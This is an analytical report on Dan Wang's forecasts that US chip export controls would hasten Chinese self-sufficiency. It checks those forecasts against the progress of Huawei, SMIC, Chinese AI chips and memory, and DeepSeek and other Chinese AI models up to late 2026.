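# Dan Wang's forecasts that US chip export controls would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

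## What did Dan Wang say US chip controls would do to China?

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who writes about Chinese industry, came to argue that US restrictions on chip sales to Chinese companies would hurt those companies at first but make China technologically stronger in the long run. He worked in China for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics from 2017 to 2023, according to the online magazine ChinaFile (2025). The United States began imposing the restrictions while he was there. He then joined Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and later Stanford's Hoover Institution. His book *Breakneck* came out in August 2025, according to his website.

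Chipmakers name each generation of production, called a process node, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. The central step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most other chips. Factories also need equipment to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, and chip designers need specialised software. Wang told The Wire China, a business magazine, in 2021 that China's greatest weakness was in this equipment and software, most of it American.

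Export controls are US rules that require a licence, which the government often refuses, to sell listed goods or technology to certain countries or firms. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. The main steps have been:

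- 2018: The US cuts off the telecoms equipment maker ZTE from American parts, then puts the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List.
- May 2019: Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, joins the list. DigiChina, a research project on Chinese technology policy, also records a change to the foreign direct product rule in May 2020, aimed at Huawei's suppliers. Commerce widens it that August.
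- December 2020: SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, joins the list.
- 7 October 2022: Commerce bars sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI processors, and of the equipment to make such chips. It also restricts Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, as Wilse-Samson sets out in *Chapter 4: High Technology Competition*. EUV machines had been out of Chinese buyers' reach since 2019.
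- October 2023: New limits catch the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.
- December 2024: The controls reach high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors, and more types of equipment.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that he will let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, a decision that Buchanan and Pottinger (2025) attacked in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*.
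- November 2026: Commerce restricts sales of AI chips to data centres abroad, to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in third countries. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

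### How the argument developed, 2018 to 2020

In his *2018 letter*, one of the yearly essays on his website, Wang mentioned a report for clients on the long-term outlook for Chinese semiconductors and "how export controls can derail that progress". The letter does not suggest that controls might speed up that progress, a view he took later.

A year later, in his *2019 letter*, he called China's technological foundations fragile and said the trade war was the clearest proof. US restrictions had driven ZTE close to bankruptcy, crippled Fujian Jinhua and dealt Huawei a major blow. He expected Chinese firms to keep suffering over the medium term, because they would struggle to buy leading technology and tariffs would shut them out of the most demanding consumer market. But he was optimistic about China in the long term, and wrote that "US controls can only be successful in the short term". He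 reasoned that Chinese workers made most of the world's goods and learned from making them, that the home market was huge, and that US sanctions had given companies and the government the will to replace American products.

Of these grounds for optimism, only the will to replace American products came from the controls, since the workforce and the market would have existed anyway. So the 2019 letter mostly supports the claim that controls will fail to stop China, which is weaker than the claim that they will speed it up. Wang did point towards the stronger claim when he wrote that the US was triggering a "Sputnik moment" in China, a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending on science. He also conceded that his optimistic case was "theoretical and a priori". Workers might not understand their tools well enough to reproduce them, policy might keep domestic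 competition weak, and cheap labour might make investment in advanced software and robots hard to justify.

His article *The Rising Risks for Chinese Firms*, in the March/April 2020 issue of the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT, has the same balance. Wang wrote that the ZTE affair had shocked Chinese policymakers and made their semiconductor drive more urgent. But he thought the drive would probably succeed mainly because of the growth of China's electronics industry, whose firms already sold over 40 percent of the world's smartphones. He treated US policy mainly as an extra obstacle, and did not compare how China would do with and without the controls.

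On 18 December 2020, Bloomberg Opinion published Wang's column "New U.S. Restrictions Will Help Make China Great Again", which is listed in the references for *Assessing Chinese Industrial Policy and the Impact of U.S. Export Controls* (2021), a podcast by the think tank ITIF with Wang as guest. In his *2020 letter*, Wang described the column as being about how much the US actions could change Chinese industrial policy. He reasoned that the Chinese state had long wanted self-sufficiency, with Chinese firms meeting China's own demand for technology, while private companies had wanted the best components, which were usually American. By cutting off some of these companies and frightening the rest, the US had given them the same interest as the state. This argument made Wang known on the subject and remained central to his later writing on the controls.

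In the same letter, Wang compared Huawei to NASA. In the 1960s NASA bought early computer chips for their performance, with little concern for cost, and became the young industry's first serious customer. Wang argued that Huawei was now in that position, as a rich and technically capable company desperate for parts. But he also thought the Chinese state might repeat its old mistakes and Chinese engineers might never end the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, though he considered complete failure unlikely.

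### The forecast of July 2021

Wang made the most testable version of this argument in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China's Sputnik Moment?* He judged it "likely that in a decade" China would have made "greater technological advancements" under the export controls than if the US had not forced leading Chinese companies to buy from weak domestic suppliers.

The forecast covers the decade from July 2021, so it remains open until July 2031. Even then, a count of Chinese chips or patents will not settle it, because Wang predicted how China's progress under US controls would differ from its progress without them, and only one of those cases will have happened. He did not put a number on "likely" or say how to measure technological advancement. The essay covers aircraft, cars and solar panels as well as semiconductors, so people could disagree about which industries should count.

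Wang compared broad export controls with a moderate US policy, not with inaction. He approved of the stricter screening of Chinese investment in US companies and of prosecutions for stealing trade secrets, and he imagined a United States that had taken those measures "and stopped there". In that case, he wrote, Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015, "would have likely played out in the usual way", with ministries and inefficient state-owned enterprises in charge. The forecast also rests on a low opinion of Chinese planning. If the state could have built a strong chip industry by itself, the controls would have made much less difference.

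Wang was critical of that planning. A 2006 science and technology plan had created 16 "megaprojects" with a combined $5 billion to $6 billion a year, and he thought they had not appreciably improved the country's capabilities. Made in China 2025 came with very precise targets. Those in one advisory document included Chinese semiconductor production equal to between 49 and 75 percent of the domestic market in 2030, and mastery of EUV lithography by Chinese industry by 2025. Wang credited the successes, in fields such as electronics and the consumer internet, mainly to private entrepreneurs who had kept their distance from the state.

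Wang wrote that nothing Washington did could now turn the Chinese state away from self-sufficiency, but that private Chinese companies might still prefer American technology if they could get it. He therefore argued that the US should roll back its most punitive restrictions while continuing to target firms with obvious military ties or a part in human rights abuses. Otherwise, he warned, American firms would lose sales and perhaps their lead, and a more self-reliant China would have less to fear from sanctions if it attacked Taiwan.

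This advice is in tension with Wang's 2020 letter from seven months earlier, which stressed how easily trust is destroyed and said the US could no longer credibly guarantee supplies to Chinese firms. If so, a rollback would not fully restore the old buying habits, since any later president could reverse it. The advice works only if companies want better parts enough to accept the risk of losing them.

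### How the controls were supposed to help

Wang's argument starts with unreliable supply. One company told him that US political actions had become "as unpredictable as major earthquakes", with the same effect on supply chains. The fear spread well beyond the firms on the Entity List. Wang cited a report in The Economist that even Chinese poultry farmers wondered whether they could keep importing American chicks. Unreliable supply gives a company reason to find a second supplier, though not necessarily a Chinese one. Wang told The Wire China that companies were moving their purchases to European and other Asian vendors as well as domestic ones, and some Japanese firms were already advertising themselves as more dependable than their American competitors. The foreign direct product rule denied Huawei many of these alternatives, because it also covered foreign suppliers that used US technology.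 Companies outside the rule's reach had less reason to switch to Chinese suppliers.

Political pressure added to that push. Beijing had urged companies to buy Chinese for years, but the best private firms had resisted because inferior parts would have ruined their products. Wang noted that, apart from its processor, a Huawei phone contained about as much Chinese hardware as an iPhone. After the sanctions, executives could no longer defend American components as the safe commercial choice. Wang said the US had removed the "political room" to refuse. He concluded that what private firms would now do on their own mattered more than the next big government plan.

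Weak suppliers would then gain demanding customers, which is the point of the NASA comparison. A small Chinese chip or equipment maker had no hope of selling to Huawei while Huawei could buy from the world's best. Once Huawei lost that access, the small firm received orders, cash, technical help and a chance to improve by serving a buyer that knew exactly what it needed. Wang thought this more promising than earlier attempts because China now had such buyers. Twenty years before, Taiwanese companies had assembled many of the computers made in China, and they had no interest in inferior Chinese chips. By 2021 Chinese brands sold smartphones, computers, electric vehicles and refrigerators in huge numbers, and the state could persuade or compel them to buy local.

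Comparing Huawei to NASA makes Huawei's position look stronger than it was in two respects. NASA's suppliers worked in the most advanced electronics industry of their day, and no foreign government was keeping tools from them. Chinese chipmakers had neither advantage, and Wang acknowledged to The Wire China that in the worst case they would have to wait for Chinese equipment makers to catch up before they could manufacture at all. Huawei also needed money to help its suppliers advance, and its wealth was less secure than a space agency's budget. The Foreign Affairs essay itself reported that the company's smartphone sales were collapsing under the controls.

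The last step in Wang's argument was that Chinese engineers had to reproduce existing technology, which he considered easier than inventing it because it was already known to be possible. He also wrote in 2019 that a technology rarely has only one path to a product. For chips in particular, he argued that each new process node had become so expensive that progress at the frontier might slow and give followers time to catch up. He also expected much of the growth in demand to come from objects such as traffic lights, for which older chips are good enough.

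Two broader premises support the chain. The first is that technology consists above all of what Wang calls process knowledge, the practical know-how of experienced workers, rather than tools or written instructions such as blueprints. Someone with a well-equipped kitchen and a detailed recipe may still not know how to cook. His favourite evidence was the iPhone. Apple trained huge numbers of Chinese workers to assemble it, and he cited an academic estimate that the Chinese share of the value added per phone rose from 4 to 25 percent in about a decade. The second premise is that no country keeps an important technology to itself for long. Britain tried to control exports of its textile machinery in the 18th century, but American firms hired people who had memorised the designs, including Samuel Slater.

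Both premises are plausible, but neither shows how soon China would become self-sufficient. Textile technology did escape from Britain, but a delay of ten or twenty years would serve many of the purposes of a US export control. The argument from know-how can also support the opposite conclusion. In 2019 Wang based it on Chinese workers' use of the latest tools. Equipment controls take away some of those tools, and the October 2022 rules took away American engineers who knew how to run them. If people learn by practice, chipmakers without the best machines lose practice as well as output. Wang had already told The Wire China that Chinese manufacturers had not accumulated enough know-how even when they could buy nearly everything.

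### What he kept and what he changed

The controls of October 2022 were far broader than those Wang had in mind when he made his forecast. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed him on 27 October about the controls and how his views of China had changed. By 2023 Wang was more pessimistic about chips. In 2021 he had estimated, generously, that Chinese chip manufacturing was around five years behind the leader. In *Dan Wang, China specialist* (2023), he told the economics writer Noah Smith that the gap was "at best 10 years". He still expected China to close it eventually because, as he had argued before, China only had to reinvent what others had made.

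The most important change in Wang's view came in his *China notes, July '23*. The Communist Party had created a central commission to direct science and technology, which Wang saw as a decisive turn to top-down control, with chips treated like a space programme. He called this turn "fairly negative for overall tech development". He thought chips were the harder problem because a chipmaker has to work with many suppliers and customers in a commercial market, while a space agency can control its whole supply chain and has one basic task, to lift a heavy object.

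This criticism weakens his own forecast. In 2021 he expected the controls to shift the initiative from ministries to private firms, and predicted that development would have been state-led without them. Two years later he described state-led development under the controls. Private companies still had reasons to buy Chinese, so their interests still aligned with the state's, but the state was using that alignment in the way he had least confidence in.

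In the July notes, Wang still predicted that China would, in the long term, mostly repair its weaknesses in chips and aviation, with "good enough products" a few years behind the global leaders. He no longer expected Chinese firms to become full peers of ASML or Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, and he thought they would be less organised and less profitable. This forecast was more modest than the one in his 2019 letter, where he expected Chinese companies to reach the frontier and push it forward. The notes also leave out the comparison with how China would have done without controls. In an interview with Foreign Policy the year after he left China, he said he did not regard the country's technological rise as inevitable.

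By 2025 Wang had shifted his emphasis from the controls to China's own strengths. Ross Douthat, introducing an interview with him for The New York Times, *Does the Future Belong to China?* (2025), described Wang's book *Breakneck* as a compelling case that Chinese power could surpass America's. In *The Real China Model*, published in Foreign Affairs the same year, Wang and Arthur Kroeber credited China's progress to its electricity and digital networks and to a massive workforce with advanced manufacturing knowledge. They thought US sanctions were unlikely to push it off course, and called the American mix of export controls, tariffs and scattered industrial policy "ineffective". This is a weaker claim than Wang's 2021 forecast, since controls can fail to slow China down without speeding it up.

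## Has China's chip industry developed as he expected?

Wang's main forecast runs to 2031, but he also made smaller predictions about Chinese chips, and there is already evidence on most of them. They come mainly from his interview with The Wire China on 7 March 2021 and his notes of July 2023. Few had a deadline, so several of the verdicts in this section could still change.

| Date | Prediction | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
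|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chinese firms will reach the leading edge and push it forward | Chip manufacturing remains well behind | Too early |
| March 2021 | Controls will devastate particular firms but not destroy the electronics industry | Huawei's phone business collapsed, other Chinese brands carried on | Borne out |
| March 2021 | Without US relief, Huawei will hardly sell smartphones | Huawei leads the Chinese market | Partly: right at first, then wrong |
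| March 2021 | SMIC, about five years behind TSMC, will not lead in the short to medium term | SMIC is still more than five years behind | Borne out |
| March 2021 | The most advanced chips may find few new uses | AI has created enormous demand for them | Not borne out |
| July 2023 | China will "mostly patch up" its weakness in chips, with products a few years behind | Roughly true of phone chips, but AI chips are scarce | Partly |
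| July 2023 | Chinese firms will not become full peers of ASML and TSMC | No Chinese EUV machine, and half of TSMC's transistor density | Borne out so far |

### Huawei's collapse and return

Huawei was the clearest case of a company that the controls devastated. Wang told The Wire China that phones had brought in over half of its revenue and that it could no longer buy enough parts to make them. He expected it to survive, perhaps by moving into cars, but said that "a Huawei that isn't really selling smartphones" or 5G base stations would not be the company people used to know.

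The next two years went much as he expected. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. It lost access to TSMC in late 2020, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei then used Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G. Apple took many of Huawei's customers. SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* put Apple's gain at roughly 35 to 45 million iPhones.

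Huawei returned in 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Kirin 9000S processor made by SMIC. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC used a 7-nanometre-class process called N+2, reputedly a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The phone showed that SMIC could supply a complex processor for a commercial product using only the older DUV lithography. SemiAnalysis judged that the chip would have been close to the leading chips in 2021.

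SMIC had already shipped chips from an earlier 7-nanometre process in 2022, before the broad controls of that October, so the phone was not proof of a sudden breakthrough, as many people believed. The phone also did not show what each chip cost, how many defective ones SMIC had to discard, or whether the company could go much further without EUV machines.

Huawei's sales recovered strongly. In 2025 it shipped 46.7 million phones in China and took 16.4 percent of the market, just ahead of Apple and vivo, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Jiemian's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*. Its share rose to 22.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, from 18.1 percent a year earlier, according to IDC's *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China's Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026). Four other Chinese brands, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Honor,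 together held about 56 percent, so the wider industry had survived.

IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) reports that China's smartphone market shrank by 15.4 percent year on year in the third quarter of 2026, while Huawei's shipments grew by 17.3 percent. Huawei shipped about 12.2 million phones, 21.1 percent of the total, according to *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

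Better chips explain only part of this growth. IDC stresses that Huawei held its prices steady in the second quarter while most rivals raised theirs to cover the rising cost of memory. Huawei is also far smaller than it used to be. Wang described a company that needed parts for hundreds of millions of phones, but its phone shipments within China in 2025 were less than 4 percent of the world total.

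Even so, Wang was too pessimistic about Huawei. His prediction was conditional on the US giving no relief, and the Qualcomm chips were limited relief, but they did not restore Huawei's leading position. Huawei recovered by using processors from a weaker domestic supplier, the kind of partnership Wang had described when he compared the company with NASA.

### SMIC's distance from TSMC

Wang estimated in 2021 that SMIC was five years behind TSMC, and the gap has not closed since. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified in the Kirin 9030, the processor in a phone Huawei released in late 2025. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. One of its analysts, quoted by Tom's Hardware, wrote that N+3 "remains substantially less scaled" than the 5-nanometre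 processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2020, so SMIC was more than five years behind at the end of 2025.

SMIC gets this far by multi-patterning, which means building up a layer's pattern in several steps because a DUV machine cannot print the finest lines in one exposure. Each extra step adds time, expense and a chance of error. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 in their own laboratory and found that its narrowest wire spacing is 32.5 nanometres. That is tighter than the 36 nanometres in current Intel processors, but they call the comparison cherry-picked. N+3 matches the overall density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that is several generations old, but N+3 is costlier and less mature.

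The research group Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's newest AI chips, Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, and SMIC to get no denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. If SMIC reaches that level only around 2030, it will have done so ten years after TSMC, which is the figure Wang gave in his revised 2023 estimate.

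Phone performance doesn't show the full gap, because good design can partly make up for an older process. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its energy efficiency is much worse. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. This is close to what Wang imagined in July 2023, when he wrote of Chinese chips that might fall short of the latest iPhone but would suit most electric vehicles.

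Huawei designed its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, to get around the limits of SMIC's process by stacking one layer of silicon on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. According to an outside analysis of photographs of the chip, in IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), SMIC makes the computing layer on N+3 and the memory layer on N+2. Huawei says that effective density rose by about 55 percent, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The figure presumably counts two layers of silicon against the area of one, so its apparent similarity to TSMC's density does not mean that SMIC can print smaller transistors.

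The research firm Bernstein estimated that the chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, but warned that heat and yield remained problems. Huawei puts it only in the most expensive phones of the range. The Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro carry other chips, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, and that TSMC aims to mass-produce such chips from 2028. Huawei would therefore be about three years behind TSMC even if it met its target.

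Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are much less firm. SemiAnalysis thought the yield of N+2 was good in 2023, while TechInsights expects N+3 to have significant yield problems. Huawei's design choices point towards the second view. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the pieces to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks the reason was probably yield, because a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect.

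In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity, which was equivalent to 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier to $3.19 billion. Customers in China provided 90.8 percent of it, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

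These totals cover every process SMIC runs, old and new, so we can't tell from them how many advanced chips it can make. But they fit Wang's expectation that demand would grow for ordinary chips in ordinary objects. Industrial and automotive customers accounted for 19.3 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue, up from 11.9 percent a year earlier, while the smartphone share fell from 21.5 to 14.3 percent.

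### AI chips and memory

Wang misjudged demand for the most advanced chips. In 2021 he told The Wire China that the iPhone had been the main reason to make them, that the world smartphone market was shrinking, and that further uses were becoming harder to see. This was one reason he thought China could catch up. AI has since given chipmakers a strong reason to keep advancing, and TSMC plans to bring a 1.6-nanometre process into production by 2028.

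Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI processors. Epoch AI estimated both companies' output in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

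Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh that of the B300. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the Epoch AI study, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay around four years behind through 2030. The comparison uses rated performance, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature. However, Huawei links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

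A lag of four years fits Wang's phrase "a few years". But he also wrote that the lag would leave China "at not too serious of a disadvantage", which is harder to defend for AI. Carmakers can use older chips with little loss, but building a large AI system takes enormous computing power, and Huawei's chips are both weaker and fewer.

In China itself, Huawei looks much stronger. Its chairman Eric Xu has said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the market for AI servers. But politics in both the US and China has pushed Nvidia out of much of that market, so these sales are weak evidence of how the chips compare.

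The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix next to processors made by TSMC. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts.

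China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is doing better with ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its chips in some of Huawei's top phones, and they appear to be about one generation behind the Samsung chips in other top Huawei phones. Chinese suppliers are two generations behind in high-bandwidth memory, but they are expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its capacity for this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

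Even with that growth, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about factory expansion and yields, but across Epoch AI's whole range, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei. The same growth would ease the memory shortage considerably, and by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's individual chips would matter more.

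### Equipment and EUV machines

In 2021 Wang named equipment and design software as China's greatest weakness, and this remains true of lithography. SMIC reached its N+3 process with machines it bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's progress therefore does not show that Chinese toolmakers can equip an advanced factory.

China's science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020 already called for a Chinese DUV lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips (Hoover Institution, 2023). SMIC still works without the more advanced EUV machines, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made ones are unlikely to arrive until after 2030.

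A rising domestic share of equipment purchases can overstate China's progress towards self-sufficiency. A factory might buy Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and most other steps and still be unable to make advanced chips without one foreign lithography machine. The steps for which China has no adequate supplier therefore matter more than the average across all steps.

All this supports Wang's 2023 judgement that Chinese firms would not become full peers of ASML and TSMC. So far, it gives little support to the expectation in his 2019 letter that Chinese companies would push the frontier forward. LogicFolding is the best candidate for such an advance, since Huawei has used it in a mass-produced phone. But Huawei does not plan to use it in AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia expects to sell AI chips with stacked logic in 2028, made on a far denser process.

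### Why self-sufficiency figures disagree

Published estimates of China's self-sufficiency in chips vary widely. The Hoover Institution put the output of firms headquartered in China at about 6.6 percent of the country's chip consumption in 2021. Caixin Global (2025) reported that China makes about half of the chips it consumes. Four years of growth cannot plausibly explain the difference, which probably comes mostly from differences in what was counted.

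Suppose a country buys 90 simple chips at $1 each and 10 advanced processors at $100 each. Its factories make 50 of the simple chips and none of the processors. The country then makes 50 percent of its chips by number, but less than 5 percent by value. If a foreign company owns the factory that makes 20 of those chips, domestic firms make only 30 percent by number and under 3 percent by value, and all four figures are correct.

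Chinese companies are strongest in cheap, older chips, so their share of production looks larger when measured by units than by value. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also run factories in China, and their output counts as domestic production if measured by location but not by ownership. Wang's argument was about Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers, so ownership and value are the better test of it.

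Dividing China's chip output by its consumption is also an imprecise measure of self-sufficiency. China assembles electronics for the whole world, and many of the chips counted as its consumption are exported inside phones and computers. Some Chinese-made chips are sold to foreign buyers, so the ratio is not quite the share of demand that domestic firms meet. And if expensive Nvidia processors disappear from the Chinese market, the domestic share by value rises even if Chinese factories do not increase output.

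These differences affect how close China appears to be to its official 2030 target of 49.10 to 75.13 percent. The Hoover figure is measured more like the target because both compare output with the domestic market, although the target may count foreign-owned factories in China. The Hoover share would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from 6.6 percent in 2021 to reach the bottom of the range. Caixin's figure already falls inside the range, but this means China has met its target early only if both use the same measure. Wang told The Wire China that such targets "should be taken seriously but not literally", and he expected China to miss most of them.

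## Do DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models bear out the forecast?

Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones, which supports Wang's forecast less than it seems to. He predicted that controls would strengthen Chinese technology by pushing Chinese firms to buy from domestic suppliers. But DeepSeek, the lab that made Chinese AI famous, trained its best-known models on American chips.

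### Wang on AI before DeepSeek

In 2019 Wang said Chinese firms had a "plausible shot" at leading in AI, but he attached little importance to it. He thought AI and similar fields were closer to "speculative science projects" than to real industries. In his view, AI was mostly a vague product or an add-on service, and its revenue was hard to determine. He preferred to judge China by semiconductors, machine tools and aviation, where its record was poor and progress was easier to measure.

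After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, China's position looked worse. Wang told Smith in 2023 that he was "puzzled by China and AI". Chinese researchers had produced many papers and patents, and the Politburo had held study sessions on AI, but he could not see the results. He wondered whether Chinese firms were working on secretive government projects, and doubted that they would succeed without learning from the market.

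By July 2023, Chinese companies had chatbots, some with impressive benchmark scores, but had not released them to the general public. Wang thought a lack of advanced chips and a shortage of training text in Chinese might be holding the companies back. But Chinese companies rarely hesitate to launch substandard products to get in early, so he concluded that regulators were the stronger obstacle. He suspected that China's leaders saw chatbots much as they saw social media, as a political risk with little economic benefit.

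The investor Kai-Fu Lee had argued that America leads in inventing AI while China is better placed to put it to use. Wang wrote that this argument would need revising if most Chinese consumers still had no access to homegrown alternatives to ChatGPT at the end of 2023.

China passed the test four months before the deadline. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, after regulators had approved it and several rivals, and in late December Baidu announced that it had more than 100 million users. This supports Wang's diagnosis, because the chatbots appeared once regulators allowed them, without any easing of the chip controls. But the test was easy because it measured access, not quality, and the result has no bearing on whether export controls help or hurt China.

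### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab funded by a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this figure covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments with designs and data. A rental price also doesn't show the cost of buying a cluster and employing the people who run it.

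V3 still took little computing time to train. Meta reported about 11 times as much for its Llama 3.1 405B model, at 30.84 million hours on the similar H100 chip. SemiAnalysis judged that V3, with a composite benchmark score of 94.1, had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 95.5 and had been released seven months earlier.

Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Another technique compressed the model's record of earlier text, which saves memory when people use the model.

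DeepSeek developed one of its methods to work around a limit that resulted from US export controls. Nvidia built the H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the October 2022 controls. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers therefore scheduled the work so that chips calculated and exchanged data at the same time, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle the exchange.

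R1, released in January 2025, is a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and rewarded correct solutions. The model produced several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek scored each one against the group's average, so it did not need a second large model to evaluate them. DeepSeek later said this stage cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

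The controls probably encouraged some of this ingenuity, but not in the way Wang had described. DeepSeek kept its American supplier and learned to get more out of restricted chips. V3 and R1 are good evidence of Chinese skill in writing software and making efficient use of limited hardware, but they do not show any progress towards self-sufficiency in chips.

DeepSeek's efficiency did not remove the need for more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a closed meeting in China six days after R1 came out, dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders concluded that demand for computing power would remain strong, according to notes translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025). A lab that halves the cost of training can train a better model for the same money, so efficient methods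 are worth more to a company with more chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In his *2025 letter*, Wang wrote that China was behind the US in AI, "but not by years". He had no doubt that American reasoning models were more sophisticated than DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen. But he expected Chinese labs to follow closely even if an American lab built a superintelligence, and he thought China would benefit from its electricity supply and its many AI researchers.

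More precise estimates range from about two to ten months. Most of them cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading Chinese labs release their models this way while the leading American labs keep theirs closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the model's own weights becoming public. R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then the world's best open-weight model, about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

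The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from that day, the lag at release was 52 days. Willison also reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time.

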